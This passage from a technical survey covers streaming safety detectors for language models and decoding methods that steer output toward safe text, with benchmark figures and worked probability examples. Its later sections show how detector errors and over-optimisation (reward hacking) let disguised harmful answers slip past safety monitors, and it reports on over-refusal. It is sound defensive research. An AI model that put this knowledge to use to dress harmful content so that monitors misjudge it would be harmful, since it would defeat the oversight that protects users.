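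Another language model then had to judge the prefix itself unsafe, under instructions not to guess what came next. The team added this check because models sometimes write harmful continuations of harmless prefixes, which makes innocent tokens look risky. As a result, Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to detect harm already in the text, although its labels started as forecasts. StreamGuard still forecasts harm, so it could rate "To build a bomb, first you must" as high-risk, while Qwen3Guard-Stream could rate it as safe.

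SentGuard gives a verdict at the end of each sentence. Its training set contains 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra prefixes from around the first unsafe sentence. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba's AAIG group, describes a probe trained on answers with labeled segments, using only positions near the end of each segment. In the main tests, PGuard produced a score every ten tokens.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needs no labels for prefixes. It uses a network called a sparse autoencoder to express the activations of a whole-answer guard model as many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers keep about 32 features that best separate labelled safe samples from unsafe ones, and a token's risk score is a weighted sum of those features. They argue that a guard model has to accumulate evidence of risk as it processes an answer, so its activations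 should already contain a score for each token. This is compatible with the theorem about full-text training, which covers a model's output on a prefix but not what its activations contain.

The table gives average F1 scores on answers, out of 100, beside the score of the 8-billion-parameter whole-answer Qwen3Guard in the same paper.

| Detector | Unit of judgment | Training labels | F1 | Whole-answer Qwen3Guard |
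|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Token | First unsafe token, from continuations and a judge model | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| StreamGuard 8B, Kavumba and colleagues | Token | Average harmfulness of 16 continuations | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| SentGuard, Yu and colleagues | Sentence | Verdicts on full answers and on prefixes | 88.7 | 88.5 |
| PGuard (recurrent version), *PGuard* | Every ten tokens | Verdicts on segments | 86.0 | 86.6 |
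| NExT-Guard, Fang and colleagues | Token | Labels for whole samples only | 84.3 | 77.7 |

Scores are only comparable within a row, because the papers used different benchmarks and settings. The single detector in the last column, for example, has averages ranging from 77.7 to 88.5. Qwen3Guard-Stream lost 2.8 points by judging prefixes, while StreamGuard and PGuard came closer to the whole-answer version. SentGuard's 88.7 is for finished answers, so it doesn't measure streaming, but it shows that training on prefixes did not harm ordinary classification.

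NExT-Guard's lead over its parent model comes entirely from one of three benchmarks, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8 and the parent 63.2. The parent was ahead by two to four points on the other two. *PGuard* retested the method on activations from a general-purpose model, using its own calibration. In that test, NExT-Guard averaged 78 on the same three benchmarks and 63 on a wider set of eight. It also flagged 58 percent of the safe answers in XSTest, a benchmark in which harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The method may depend on activations from a model already trained as a guard.

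### How soon the alarm comes

The Qwen team had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. The first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged fell inside that sentence in 86 percent of the answers. Answers with written-out reasoning were harder for the detector, which caught about 67 percent of them within the first 128 tokens.

Kavumba and colleagues used the same 813 answers to compare StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream at 8 billion parameters. StreamGuard raised an alarm by the end of the marked sentence in 92.6 percent of cases and missed 4.9 percent of the answers. For Qwen3Guard-Stream, the figures were 89.9 percent and 7.9 percent. All 813 answers are unsafe, so this test can't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged everything would score perfectly. On safe answers from XSTest, the false-alarm rates were nearly equal, at 4.5 percent for StreamGuard and 4.6 percent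 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Forecasting therefore seems to have made detection earlier without increasing false alarms, although the detectors also differ in their underlying models and training data.

In 91 percent of the 813 answers, the marked sentence is the first one, so an alarm that comes too early will usually still land in the right sentence. Fang and colleagues used a finer test, in which annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream often raised its alarm well before that token, while NExT-Guard's alarms matched the annotators' marks more closely. Fang and colleagues attribute the early alarms to individual keywords. Some of these alarms could also be correct forecasts, since this test counts every forecast as premature.

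The same doubt applies to *PGuard*'s finding that 86 percent of the alarms on unsafe answers came within the first tenth of the text. That figure also excludes the unsafe answers that PGuard missed. Yu and colleagues include misses in their figure for SentGuard, which caught an average of 90.5 percent of all unsafe answers within two sentences across five benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-Stream averaged about 70 percent in the same tests.

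SentGuard also holds back each sentence until it has passed the check, so the user doesn't see the sentence that triggers the alarm. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, during which the base model writes the next sentence. In a simulation, checking a 160-token answer in 16 pieces added 576 milliseconds when generation paused for every check, and 36 milliseconds when generation continued at ordinary speeds. The user still has to wait for the first sentence.

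FreoStream reduces false alarms by adding a second check. When a small version of Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a token, a verifier predicts briefly how the answer will continue, reasons about the answer and the prediction together, and gives a verdict. The system halts only if both verdicts are "unsafe". Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the base model on four sets of sensitive but harmless prompts. The average over-refusal rate (the share of these prompts wrongly refused) fell from 28.4 to 7.2 percent. Without the second check, it was 28.7 percent.

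A larger detector, Qwen3Guard-Stream, achieved much of the same improvement without a second check. It has 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.6 billion for FreoStream's detector, and its over-refusal rate was 11.4 percent. The base model keeps generating text while the verifier reasons, for up to 1,024 tokens, so an operator has to hold that text back to be sure nothing harmful appears in the meantime.

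### How repeated checks add up

A detector that checks a finished answer once has one chance to raise a false alarm. A detector that checks every token of a 500-token answer has 500. If each token independently has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, and any alarm halts the answer, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

A detector that wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless tokens would therefore stop about two in five harmless answers. To stop only 1 percent of them, it would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless token in 50,000.

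In practice, a detector's errors are correlated. A prefix of 201 tokens contains all 200 tokens of the one before it, so whatever misled the detector at one step is usually still there at the next. False alarms might continue for a whole paragraph in an answer about overdoses and never occur in one about baking bread. The same number of flagged tokens then affects fewer answers. If false alarms come in runs of 20 tokens, a run begins at about one token in 20,000, and a 500-token answer has a 2.5 percent chance of containing one. If every run covered a whole answer, the detector would stop only 0.1 percent of harmless answers.

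*PGuard* reports that in one benchmark, about 93 percent of flagged samples had at least 50 consecutive tokens above the threshold when the probe used running averages of past activations. Without any memory of earlier tokens, 60 to 69 percent did. The flagged samples include both correct and false alarms, so these results suggest that scores persist but don't show how long a typical false alarm lasts.

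Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two flagged tokens in a row before it raises an alarm, and StreamGuard's tests on answers use the same rule. If errors were independent, this rule would almost eliminate false alarms. A 500-token answer contains 499 neighbouring pairs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of two false flags, so the risk of a false alarm would fall from 39 percent to about 0.05 percent. But if a misleading topic or phrase causes false flags in runs of 20 tokens, the rule has almost no effect, because every run contains two flagged tokens in a row.

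A running average filters out longer disturbances but delays the alarm. With a weight α on the newest score, the average at token t is

m(t) = α · score(t) + (1 − α) · m(t − 1)

With α = 0.095, which corresponds to a memory of about ten tokens, and a background score of 0.1, one token with a score of 1 raises the average only to about 0.19, well below a threshold of 0.5. If the text really turns harmful and every score is 1 from then on, the average crosses the threshold after six tokens. PGuard averages activations instead of scores, so its delay will differ, but any average responds only after some new evidence has built up.

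Checking less often also reduces false alarms. At one check every ten tokens, a 500-token answer gets 50 checks, and a 0.1 percent error rate per check gives a 4.9 percent chance of a false alarm. If the checks come at the ends of sentences, the detector also never has to judge half a clause. The benefit in Yu and colleagues' results is smaller than this arithmetic suggests. Averaged over their five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 7.4 percent of safe answers at some point, and the token-level Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged about 9.3 percent. Qwen3Guard-Stream had the lower rate on two of the five. The whole-answer detectors that flagged 45 to 59 percent of safe StreamSafe answers also judged sentence prefixes, so training on prefixes probably matters more than whether the detector checks by token or by sentence.

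A false alarm loses the whole answer if the detector halts generation, but if the detector only filters tokens, the decoder just draws another one. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per token, there would be on average one unnecessary redraw for every two 500-token answers. Most redraws would replace a word with a near equivalent, though an early change can matter more.

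## Turning the detector's score into a choice of words

Two systems can use the same detector and base model but write different text because they turn scores into token choices by different rules. Suppose, for example, that a base model has to continue "The men started to", and only four tokens are possible. "Fight" has a probability of 0.50 and leads to a prefix value of 0.40, meaning that 40 percent of the answers that continue with it end safely. The probability and value are 0.30 and 0.90 for "sing", 0.15 and 0.95 for "dance", and 0.05 and 0.10 for "kill". The value of "The men started to" is the average of these four values weighted by probability, or about 0.62.

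### Keeping only the safe endings

An operator might want the text that the base model would write if it never gave a harmful answer. One way to get it is to generate complete answers and throw away the harmful ones. Bayes' rule gives the same result one token at a time:

P(token | prefix, safe ending) = p(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

Counting answers shows why. Of 1,000 answers from the base model, 500 continue with "fight", and 200 of those end safely. Another 270 safe answers continue with "sing", about 143 with "dance" and 5 with "kill", for a total of about 618. The new probability of "fight" is therefore 200/618, or about 0.32.

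If the program applies this rule at every token, most of the values cancel, because each one multiplies the probability at one step and divides it at the next. For a whole answer, what remains is

P(answer) = p(answer) · S(answer) / V(prompt)

where S is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. Harmful answers get a probability of zero, and safe answers keep their proportions to each other. The KL divergence from the base model is −log V(prompt), the smallest possible for a model that never gives a harmful answer. For a prompt that the base model answers safely nine times in ten, that is only 0.11.

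All of this requires exact values, which no detector provides. The rule lowers the probability of "fight" only from 0.50 to 0.32 because later steps should keep the story away from bloodshed. If the detector misses the danger at those steps, the harmful endings keep much of their probability. One remedy is to raise the score to a power above 1. With a power of 3, the probability of "fight" falls to 0.08.

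### Trading safety against divergence

Many later methods use an exponential instead:

q(token) = p(token) · exp(λ · V(prefix + token)) / Z

Here λ is the steering strength. Dividing by Z, the sum of the numerators over all tokens, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the base model's probabilities don't change.

This rule is the best possible trade between safety and KL divergence, in a precise sense. Suppose an operator wants a high average value but charges a price of 1/λ for each unit of divergence. The aim is then to choose a distribution r that maximises

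Σ r(token) · V(prefix + token) − (1/λ) · KL(r‖p)

Taking logarithms in the definition of q gives λV = log(q/p) + log Z. Substituting this for V turns the quantity above into

(1/λ) · log Z − (1/λ) · KL(r‖q)

The first term doesn't depend on r, and the second is zero only when r equals q. So q is the best choice, and any other distribution does worse by its divergence from q, divided by λ.

The table applies the rules to the example. Its last column shows a hard filter that drops every token with a value below 0.5 and rescales the rest.

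| | Base model | Bayes' rule | Exponential, λ = 2 | Exponential, λ = 9 | Filter at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fight" (value 0.40) | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0 |
| "sing" (0.90) | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| "dance" (0.95) | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| "kill" (0.10) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Average value | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

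At λ = 2, the exponential rule steers far more gently than the filter. It needs a λ of about 9 to match the filter's average value of 0.92, and its divergence from the base model is then slightly smaller than the filter's, as the proof implies. The filter keeps "sing" twice as likely as "dance", as in the base model, while the exponential rule moves probability toward "dance" because its value is 0.05 higher.

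The proof covers one token at a time, on the assumption that the base model writes everything after it. Rashid and colleagues give the corresponding rule for whole answers, which is also the target of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a model on people's preferences. A program can't compute that rule directly, because its Z is a sum over every possible answer. If answers are simply safe or harmful, though, the whole-answer rule has an exact form for each token, because a fraction V of the endings gets the factor exp(λ) and the rest get 1:

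q(token) ∝ p(token) · (1 + (exp(λ) − 1) · V(prefix + token))

With λ = 2, this gives "fight" a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.28 under the token-by-token rule. As λ grows, the formula approaches Bayes' rule, under which every safe answer remains possible. The token-by-token exponential instead approaches always picking the highest-value token, so in this example the output would eventually be "dance" every time.

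### Early methods, 2019 to 2024

The methods of this period are now mostly of historical interest, though newer work still uses them as baselines. Much of the effort went into scoring many candidate tokens with little compute.

*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM; Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) changes the base model's stored activations instead of scoring candidates. It starts from the same product as Bayes' rule, the base model's probability times the classifier's. Before each token, PPLM computes which small change to the activations would most improve the classifier's score and applies it, usually repeating this process 3 to 10 times. The base model then computes its next-token probabilities from the altered activations. A penalty on KL divergence and a blend with the original probabilities keep the text from becoming nonsense that scores well.

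For detoxification, they trained a one-layer classifier on Jigsaw's comment data and used it to steer the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. On trigger strings that other researchers had optimised to make GPT-2 write racist text, steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 63.6 to 4.6 percent. On three plain prompts that each named an ethnic or religious group, toxicity fell for two, from 10 to 6 percent and from 12 to 4 percent, but rose from 8 to 10 percent for the third.

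Dathathri and colleagues argue that changing a model's activations works better than reweighting its output probabilities. When they steered toward topics such as science or religion, people judged 46.9 percent of the texts from their method, PPLM, to be on topic, compared with about 36 percent for reweighting. But the reweighting used only a list of topic words, so it could not make related words outside the list more likely. A classifier that scores each candidate word in context might have done better.

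*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) scores the entire vocabulary with little computation. It uses a small language model trained to write in two modes, toxic and non-toxic in the case of detoxification, selected by a code at the start of the text. Suppose "sing" has a probability of 0.02 in the non-toxic mode and 0.01 in the toxic mode. If both modes were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a two-in-three chance that the text is non-toxic, judging by this token alone. The full calculation also multiplies in the probabilities of all the earlier tokens and adjusts for length.

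A language model computes probabilities for every candidate token at once, so two passes, one per mode, are enough to score them all. An ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each of 20,000 or more candidates. Comparing the modes also cancels whatever they have in common. For example, a detector trained on film reviews doesn't push the base model toward writing about cinema, because film words are likely in both modes.

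In GeDi, Krause and colleagues multiply the base model's probability for each token by the detector's probability raised to a power above 1. They then filter out the tokens with the lowest detector scores, keeping every token above a set score and enough of the others to retain a minimum share of the probability. They report that GeDi made the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 significantly less toxic without loss of linguistic quality, and that it ran over 30 times faster than PPLM.

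DExperts, introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2021, uses two separate small models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic text and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic text:

q(token) ∝ p(token) · (p_expert(token) / p_anti-expert(token))^α

If the expert gives "sing" a probability of 0.02 and the anti-expert gives it 0.01, an α of 2 multiplies the word's weight by four. The ratio of the two probabilities has no upper limit, whereas GeDi's factor can't exceed 1, so a single token to which the two small models assign very different probabilities can dominate the choice.

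Papers reuse one another's figures for these methods. *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists toxicity probabilities on non-toxic prompts of 24.0 percent for PPLM, 5.5 percent for GeDi and 2.1 percent for DExperts, taken from the earlier paper on RAD. The same table gives 19.1 percent for unsteered GPT-2 Large, from a new run. PPLM's figure is probably higher than the unsteered model's because the old and new rows differ in their settings or in the version of Perspective, as Ko and colleagues acknowledge. DExperts probably did outperform GeDi, but the table can't show how much either improved on plain GPT-2.

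RAD, published by Deng and Raffel in 2023, uses a single reward model and the exponential rule. It adds the reward model's score, multiplied by the steering strength, to the log-probability of each of the most likely candidates. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it can reuse its computation on the prefix. Like FUDGE's detector, it is trained on prefixes given the whole text's label, but longer prefixes get more weight. In a ten-token text, the complete text counts ten times as much as the first token alone. When Ko and colleagues ran RAD on GPT-2 Large, the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 19.1 to 1.2 percent at the highest strength they tried.

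RAD still calls its reward model once for each candidate. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) replaces these calls with a single one. Its model computes a list of numbers for the prefix and combines it with a stored list for each token. The results on toxicity and fluency were comparable to RAD's.

The shortcut limits how finely the detector can judge words in context. If its scores are arranged in a table with a row for every prefix and a column for every token, the number of independent patterns in the table can't exceed the length of the list. Troshin and colleagues give the example of a rule that allows only some pairings of first name and surname, which can require one pattern per name. Jigsaw's comments required far fewer patterns, and RAD itself used less flexibility than its design allows. Part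 of the reason may be that most long prefixes occur only once in such data, followed by a single token. Training then gives little evidence on whether "fight" is riskier after "The men started to" than after "In the second round, the boxers continued to".

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies the same idea with general reward models. It reports an average reward 19.56 percent higher than the same decoding without steering. GPT-4 judged the steered answer better or equally good in 64.33 percent of comparisons, a figure that includes ties and is therefore higher than a plain win rate would be. Both results concern general preferences, not toxicity.

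As Rashid and colleagues describe it, ARGS scores each likely candidate as log p + λ · reward, then either samples from these scores (the exponential rule) or takes the highest. Taking the highest at λ = 2 would produce "sing" every time. Einbinder and colleagues write the score with the plain probability instead of its logarithm, which can give very unlikely tokens the highest score. With a weight of 4, a candidate with probability 0.0001 and value 1 scores 4.0001 and beats "sing", which scores 3.9. With logarithms, the candidate scores −5.2 and "sing" scores 2.4. The plain version therefore needs the restriction to likely candidates to keep out odd words.

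### Steering by the model's own activations

SASA, which Ko and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a linear probe on the base model's activations, so it needs no separate reward model. The researchers ran about two million of Jigsaw's labelled comments through the base model and recorded its activations at the last token of each. They averaged the activations of the toxic and non-toxic comments separately, then derived the flat boundary that best separates the two groups if both have the same bell-shaped spread around their averages. A candidate's margin is its distance from that boundary, positive on the non-toxic side and negative on the toxic side.

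The labels behind this boundary are coarse. A comment counted as non-toxic only if its toxicity label was exactly zero, so a comment that one rater in ten considered toxic fell into the same class as one that every rater considered toxic.

During generation, the program converts the candidate tokens' margins into positive scores that add up to 1, then applies the exponential rule to them. Because the total is fixed, the adjustment to a token can vary with the other candidates. In one example, a hostile prompt ends with "I wish you", and SASA reduces the probability of "die" from 0.03 in the unsteered model to 0.003.

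On RealToxicityPrompts' challenging prompts, which reliably lead unsteered models into toxic text, SASA lowered the expected maximum toxicity of Llama 2 7B from 0.87 to 0.43. RAD reached 0.48 with about the same perplexity. On the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, SASA lowered the same measure from 0.73 to 0.23. Ko and colleagues suggest an aligned model's activations carry more information about toxicity. An aligned model may also have more harmless continuations among its likely tokens.

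These tests favour both methods somewhat, because RAD and SASA were trained on Jigsaw's comments and Jigsaw's classifier graded the results. The results also depend on how tokens are sampled. Ko and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90 percent of the probability, and SASA changes only the probabilities of tokens in that group. If one token holds more than 90 percent by itself, SASA cannot change the choice. That fits Saglam and Kalogerias's finding that SASA had almost no effect at a very low temperature, which concentrates probability on the most likely token.

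Ko and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal and note that RAD had used the same formula without a proof. The proof takes the detector's scores as given and covers only the trade-off between those scores and the KL divergence, so the rule still suppresses a harmless word if the detector rates it as toxic.

### Dropping tokens below a threshold

Value-filtered decoding, the 2026 method by Einbinder and colleagues, replaces the exponential with a yes-or-no decision:

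q(token) = p(token) / Z if V(prefix + token) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z is now the total probability that the base model gives to the tokens that pass. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, −log Z, among all distributions that give no probability to tokens with a value below c. In the example, "sing" and "dance" have a total probability of 0.45, so the divergence is 0.80.

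Redrawing until a token passes gives exactly the probabilities in the formula, so the program doesn't need to score the whole vocabulary. If none of 40 candidates passes, it uses the one with the highest value. This would almost never happen with a passing share of 0.45, as in the example, but it would happen about two times in three with a share of 0.01.

If the values were exact, the filter would never accept a token and then reject every possible next token. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, so if the prefix has a value of at least c, some next token must too. Estimated values don't satisfy this averaging condition. In the experiments, the fallback rate stayed below 10 percent except at the strictest setting on one dataset, where it was about 70 percent. Drawing 10, 20, 40 or 80 candidates made no clear difference to safety.

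With exact values, the filter can't make answers less safe on average, and every prefix it produces has a probability of at least c of ending safely. An operator can use a sample of safe answers to choose a c that limits the share of safe answers the filter changes.

Replacing a word with a near-synonym can change the rest of the answer. Asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, the unsteered model wrote that tampering with hydrants is illegal without "permission", and then gave instructions. With the filter, it wrote "authorization", explained that hydrants are essential for fighting fires, and advised against opening them. The filter also made some answers worse. Asked about petrol bombs, the unsteered model declined and suggested learning about their history. The filtered answer started with the same disclaimer but then began to describe how to build one. Redrawing a token prevents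 only what the detector recognises, and the replacement can lead to a harmful ending that the detector misses.

CARDS, an earlier method based on the same redrawing, accepts some tokens below the threshold. In the version that Einbinder and colleagues tested, it accepts a token with probability

min(1, exp((V − τ) / b))

where τ is a threshold that changes as the answer gets longer and b sets how gradually acceptance falls off. With τ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, it would accept "fight" 37 percent of the time and "kill" 2 percent. After redraws, "fight" would end up with a probability of 0.29, close to the exponential rule at λ = 2. As b approaches zero, the rule becomes the hard filter.

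### When the detector is wrong

Suppose the detector misjudges a single token in the example. The table shows how that token's probability changes as a result.

| Error | Exponential, λ = 2 | Exponential, λ = 9 | Filter at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sing" gets 0.45 instead of 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.25 | 0.55 → 0.02 | 0.67 → 0 |
| "sing" gets 0.60 instead of 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.31 | 0.55 → 0.08 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
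| "fight" gets 0.55 instead of 0.40 | 0.28 → 0.34 | 0.01 → 0.04 | 0 → 0.53 |

When the detector mistakenly gives "sing" a score of 0.45, the filter removes it and leaves "dance", which the base model would have chosen only 15 percent of the time. The exponential rule at λ = 2 still chooses "sing" a quarter of the time, in large part because it steers more weakly. At λ = 9, where the exponential rule reaches the same average value as the filter, the same error means it almost never chooses "sing".

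A detector error that leaves a token's score above the threshold doesn't affect the filter, but it still distorts the probabilities under the exponential rule. The filter is most vulnerable when the detector slightly overrates a risky token that is also likely. Overrating "fight" by 0.15 changes it from a forbidden token to the most probable one. The same error makes little difference under the exponential rule at either strength.

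Total variation distance measures such shifts across all tokens. For two distributions q and r it is

TV(q, r) = ½ · Σ |q(token) − r(token)|

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that q and r give to any group of tokens. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no token in common. When the detector gives "sing" a score of 0.45 instead of 0.90, the distance between the intended and actual probabilities is 0.20 for the exponential rule at λ = 2 and 0.67 for the filter.

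Einbinder and colleagues prove that if every score is within η of the true value, the exponential rule's distribution can shift by at most

tanh(λη / 2)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 toward 1. The worst case occurs when the detector overrates one group of tokens by η and underrates all the others by η. With λ = 10 and η = 0.1, a group that should have a probability of 0.27 can end up with 0.73, a shift of 0.46. With λ = 2 and the same errors, the shift is at most 0.10.

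The worst case depends only on the product of the steering strength λ and the score error η, so strong steering needs very accurate scores. At λ = 100, a common setting for RAD, errors of 0.01 are enough to produce the same worst case of 0.46.

The filter's worst case depends instead on how much probability lies near the threshold. If no token's true value is within η of c, errors of that size change nothing. Otherwise, two quantities matter. Let M₊ be the base model's probability for tokens less than η above c, and M₋ its probability for tokens up to η below. The largest possible shift is the greater of

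M₊ / Z and M₋ / (Z − M₊ + M₋)

In the example, an error of 0.1 is just enough to raise the score of "fight" from 0.40 to the threshold of 0.5. M₋ is then 0.50, and the shift can reach 0.50 / 0.95, or 0.53. Moving the threshold to 0.6 would put every token's score more than 0.1 away from it and reduce the worst case to zero, without changing which tokens pass when the scores are right. So the filter is more robust than strong exponential steering when tokens are either clearly safe or clearly risky, and less robust when many likely tokens are borderline.

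Errors of 0.1 are realistic. On the three datasets that Einbinder and colleagues used, their probe's scores differed from the observed frequency of safe answers by 0.13 to 0.20 on average. Part of that gap may arise because the probe overstates risk in general, since its training gave unsafe examples more than twice the weight of safe ones. An operator can correct for that by lowering the filter's threshold, but no threshold can correct a detector that overstates the risk of one subject and understates that of another.

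### The noise experiment of 2026

Einbinder and colleagues also tested the two rules after adding random noise to the detector's scores at each decoding step. The noise ranged from none to twice the normal spread of the scores within an answer. They compared the filter with Controlled Decoding, which in their version draws 40 candidates and applies the exponential rule to them. Across five noise levels and three datasets, the filter produced a higher share of harmless answers in 14 of 15 comparisons. The table shows these shares, in percent, for no noise and for the highest noise level.

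| Dataset | No steering | Filter, no noise | Filter, most noise | Exponential, no noise | Exponential, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76 | 93.5 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails | 86 | 92.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 |

Most figures have a standard error of about two percentage points, so several of the 14 wins could be due to chance. The filter also led on all three datasets without noise, so those three wins are not evidence of robustness to noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it lost six points as noise rose from none to the highest level, while the exponential rule lost none.

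The two methods also steered with very different strength. The exponential rule ran at λ = 0.2, which in the example above would lower the probability of "fight" only from 0.50 to 0.48. At this setting, it responds so weakly to the scores that even errors of 1, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1, could shift the probabilities by no more than 0.10. The experiment shows that the filter at these settings gives safer answers and keeps much of its advantage under noise, but not that it withstands errors better than an exponential rule of equal strength.

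The imbalance arises because the researchers matched the methods by choosing settings that correspond to roughly the same c. The filter requires every token to reach c, but the exponential rule requires only the average to reach it. In the example, the average is already 0.62 without steering, so with c = 0.5 the exponential rule would change nothing, while the filter removes "fight" and "kill".

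A related theorem in the paper uses the same matching and applies when errors push every score toward the threshold and the base model's average value is below c. The filter then achieves a higher true average value than the exponential rule whenever the filter's probability of picking a token whose true value is below c and the exponential rule's probability of picking one above c add up to less than 1. In simulations with 50 tokens and errors of 0.05, the filter's lead was 0.24 when the tokens formed two separate groups and 0.04 when they clustered near the threshold.

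Random errors did less harm than directed ones in these simulations, so the random noise in the main experiment may understate the harm from directed errors. With random noise, a detector might reject "sing" at one step and accept a similar word at the next, but a detector that classifies boxing as assault will repeat that error throughout the story.

The grading also limits what the results can show. Llama 3.1 8B both produced the safety labels used to train the probe and graded the final answers. If it wrongly labels some kind of answer safe, the probe learns to allow such answers and the grading counts them as successes. Both methods used the same probe, so this weakens the absolute figures more than the comparison between the methods. The researchers agreed with the grader on 256 of 280 answers, or 91 percent, after revising its instructions to improve agreement with human labels. Under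 those instructions, any answer that contains an explicit slur is unsafe, even if it only quotes the word or condemns it. A trial summary that quotes a defendant's slur would fail, and steering the model away from the quotation would count as an improvement in safety.

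## What happens when the score is pushed hard

A detector's errors do more damage when a system searches hard for good scores. An operator who wants safer text can raise the steering strength or, with best-of-n, have the base model write more answers for the detector to choose from. The text usually gets safer at first, but as the operator pushes further, the system starts to favour texts that the detector misjudges. A text can get a very good score because it is very safe or because the detector is badly wrong about it, and having more candidates makes it more likely that a misjudged text will get the best score. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

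### A detector that is right 99 times in 100

Suppose 89 percent of a base model's answers to a prompt are harmless and 10 percent are harmful in ways the detector recognises. The remaining 1 percent are also harmful, but the detector always gives them the lowest risk score, perhaps because they present dangerous instructions in polite textbook prose.

Best-of-n returns a harmful answer if at least one of the n answers is disguised in this way, or if all n are openly harmful. The probability is

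1 − 0.99^n + 0.1^n

| Answers written (n) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful picks | 11% | 3% | 4% | 15% | 47% |
| Harmful picks that the detector recognises | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

Writing a second answer helps a lot, because an openly harmful answer is then picked only if both are openly harmful. A third answer does slightly more harm than good. In 0.89 percent of cases it replaces an openly harmful pick with a harmless one, and in 0.97 percent it replaces a harmless pick with a disguised harmful one. With 12 or more answers, the system is worse than the base model alone. The detector's scores still improve steadily as answers are added, so an operator who watched only those scores would miss the decline.

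The damage depends on where the errors fall in the detector's ranking. If the disguised answers had the same distribution of scores as the harmless ones, best-of-n would return a disguised answer only about 1.1 percent of the time for any n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a score that is too high by the same amount for every text does no damage at any n, because the ranking stays correct.

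Stronger reweighting produces the same pattern. Suppose openly harmful answers score 0 for safety, harmless ones 0.9 and disguised harmful ones 1, and the exponential rule applies to whole answers. The share of harmful answers falls from 11 percent without steering to 2 percent at a steering strength of 5, then rises to 8 percent at 20 and 63 percent at 50. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 treats scores of 0.9 and 1 the same, so only 1.1 percent of the answers it passes are harmful. With a threshold of 0.95, it would pass only the disguised answers.

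### How many turning points there can be

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in 2023. Their experiment, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting point, then declined.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem about such curves for methods with a single strength setting, such as n in best-of-n, where a higher setting makes better-scored answers more likely. According to the theorem, average true quality changes direction at most once as the strength increases, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

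The theorem is too general because it allows any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose we change the example above so that the 0.1 percent of answers with the best scores are harmless and the disguised answers make up the next 0.9 percent. The share of harmful picks then has two turning points, as it falls to 3 percent at n = 2, climbs to 70 percent at n = 256, and falls again to 2 percent at n = 4,000.

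Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, supply the missing condition for best-of-n. Arrange all possible answers from the worst score to the best, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at rank u, where u runs from 0 to 1. The average quality of the answer that best-of-n returns is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. They prove that V never has more turning points than Q. If true quality rises and then falls along the detector's ranking, best-of-n has at most one peak. In the original example, Q is 0 up to rank 0.10, 1 from there to 0.99, and 0 above that, which gives V(n) = 0.99^n − 0.1^n, the probability of a harmless pick.

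The factor n · u^(n−1) puts more weight on the top ranks as n grows. At n = 64, about half of all picks come from the top 1 percent of scores. A test of the detector's overall accuracy weights every answer equally, so a fault confined to that top 1 percent may barely change the test result, even though it determines about half of the system's output.

The reliability of the top-ranked answers depends on the kind of errors the detector makes. Gui and colleagues show that sampling more answers always helps if the errors follow a bell curve and are independent of an answer's true quality. If very large errors are more common than a bell curve allows, best-of-n can end up no better than a random pick as n grows. The worst case is a detector whose errors are largest on the worst answers, where best-of-n can do worse than a random pick even if the errors follow a bell curve. In one simulation that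 failed this way, the detector still ranked answers with 83 percent accuracy.

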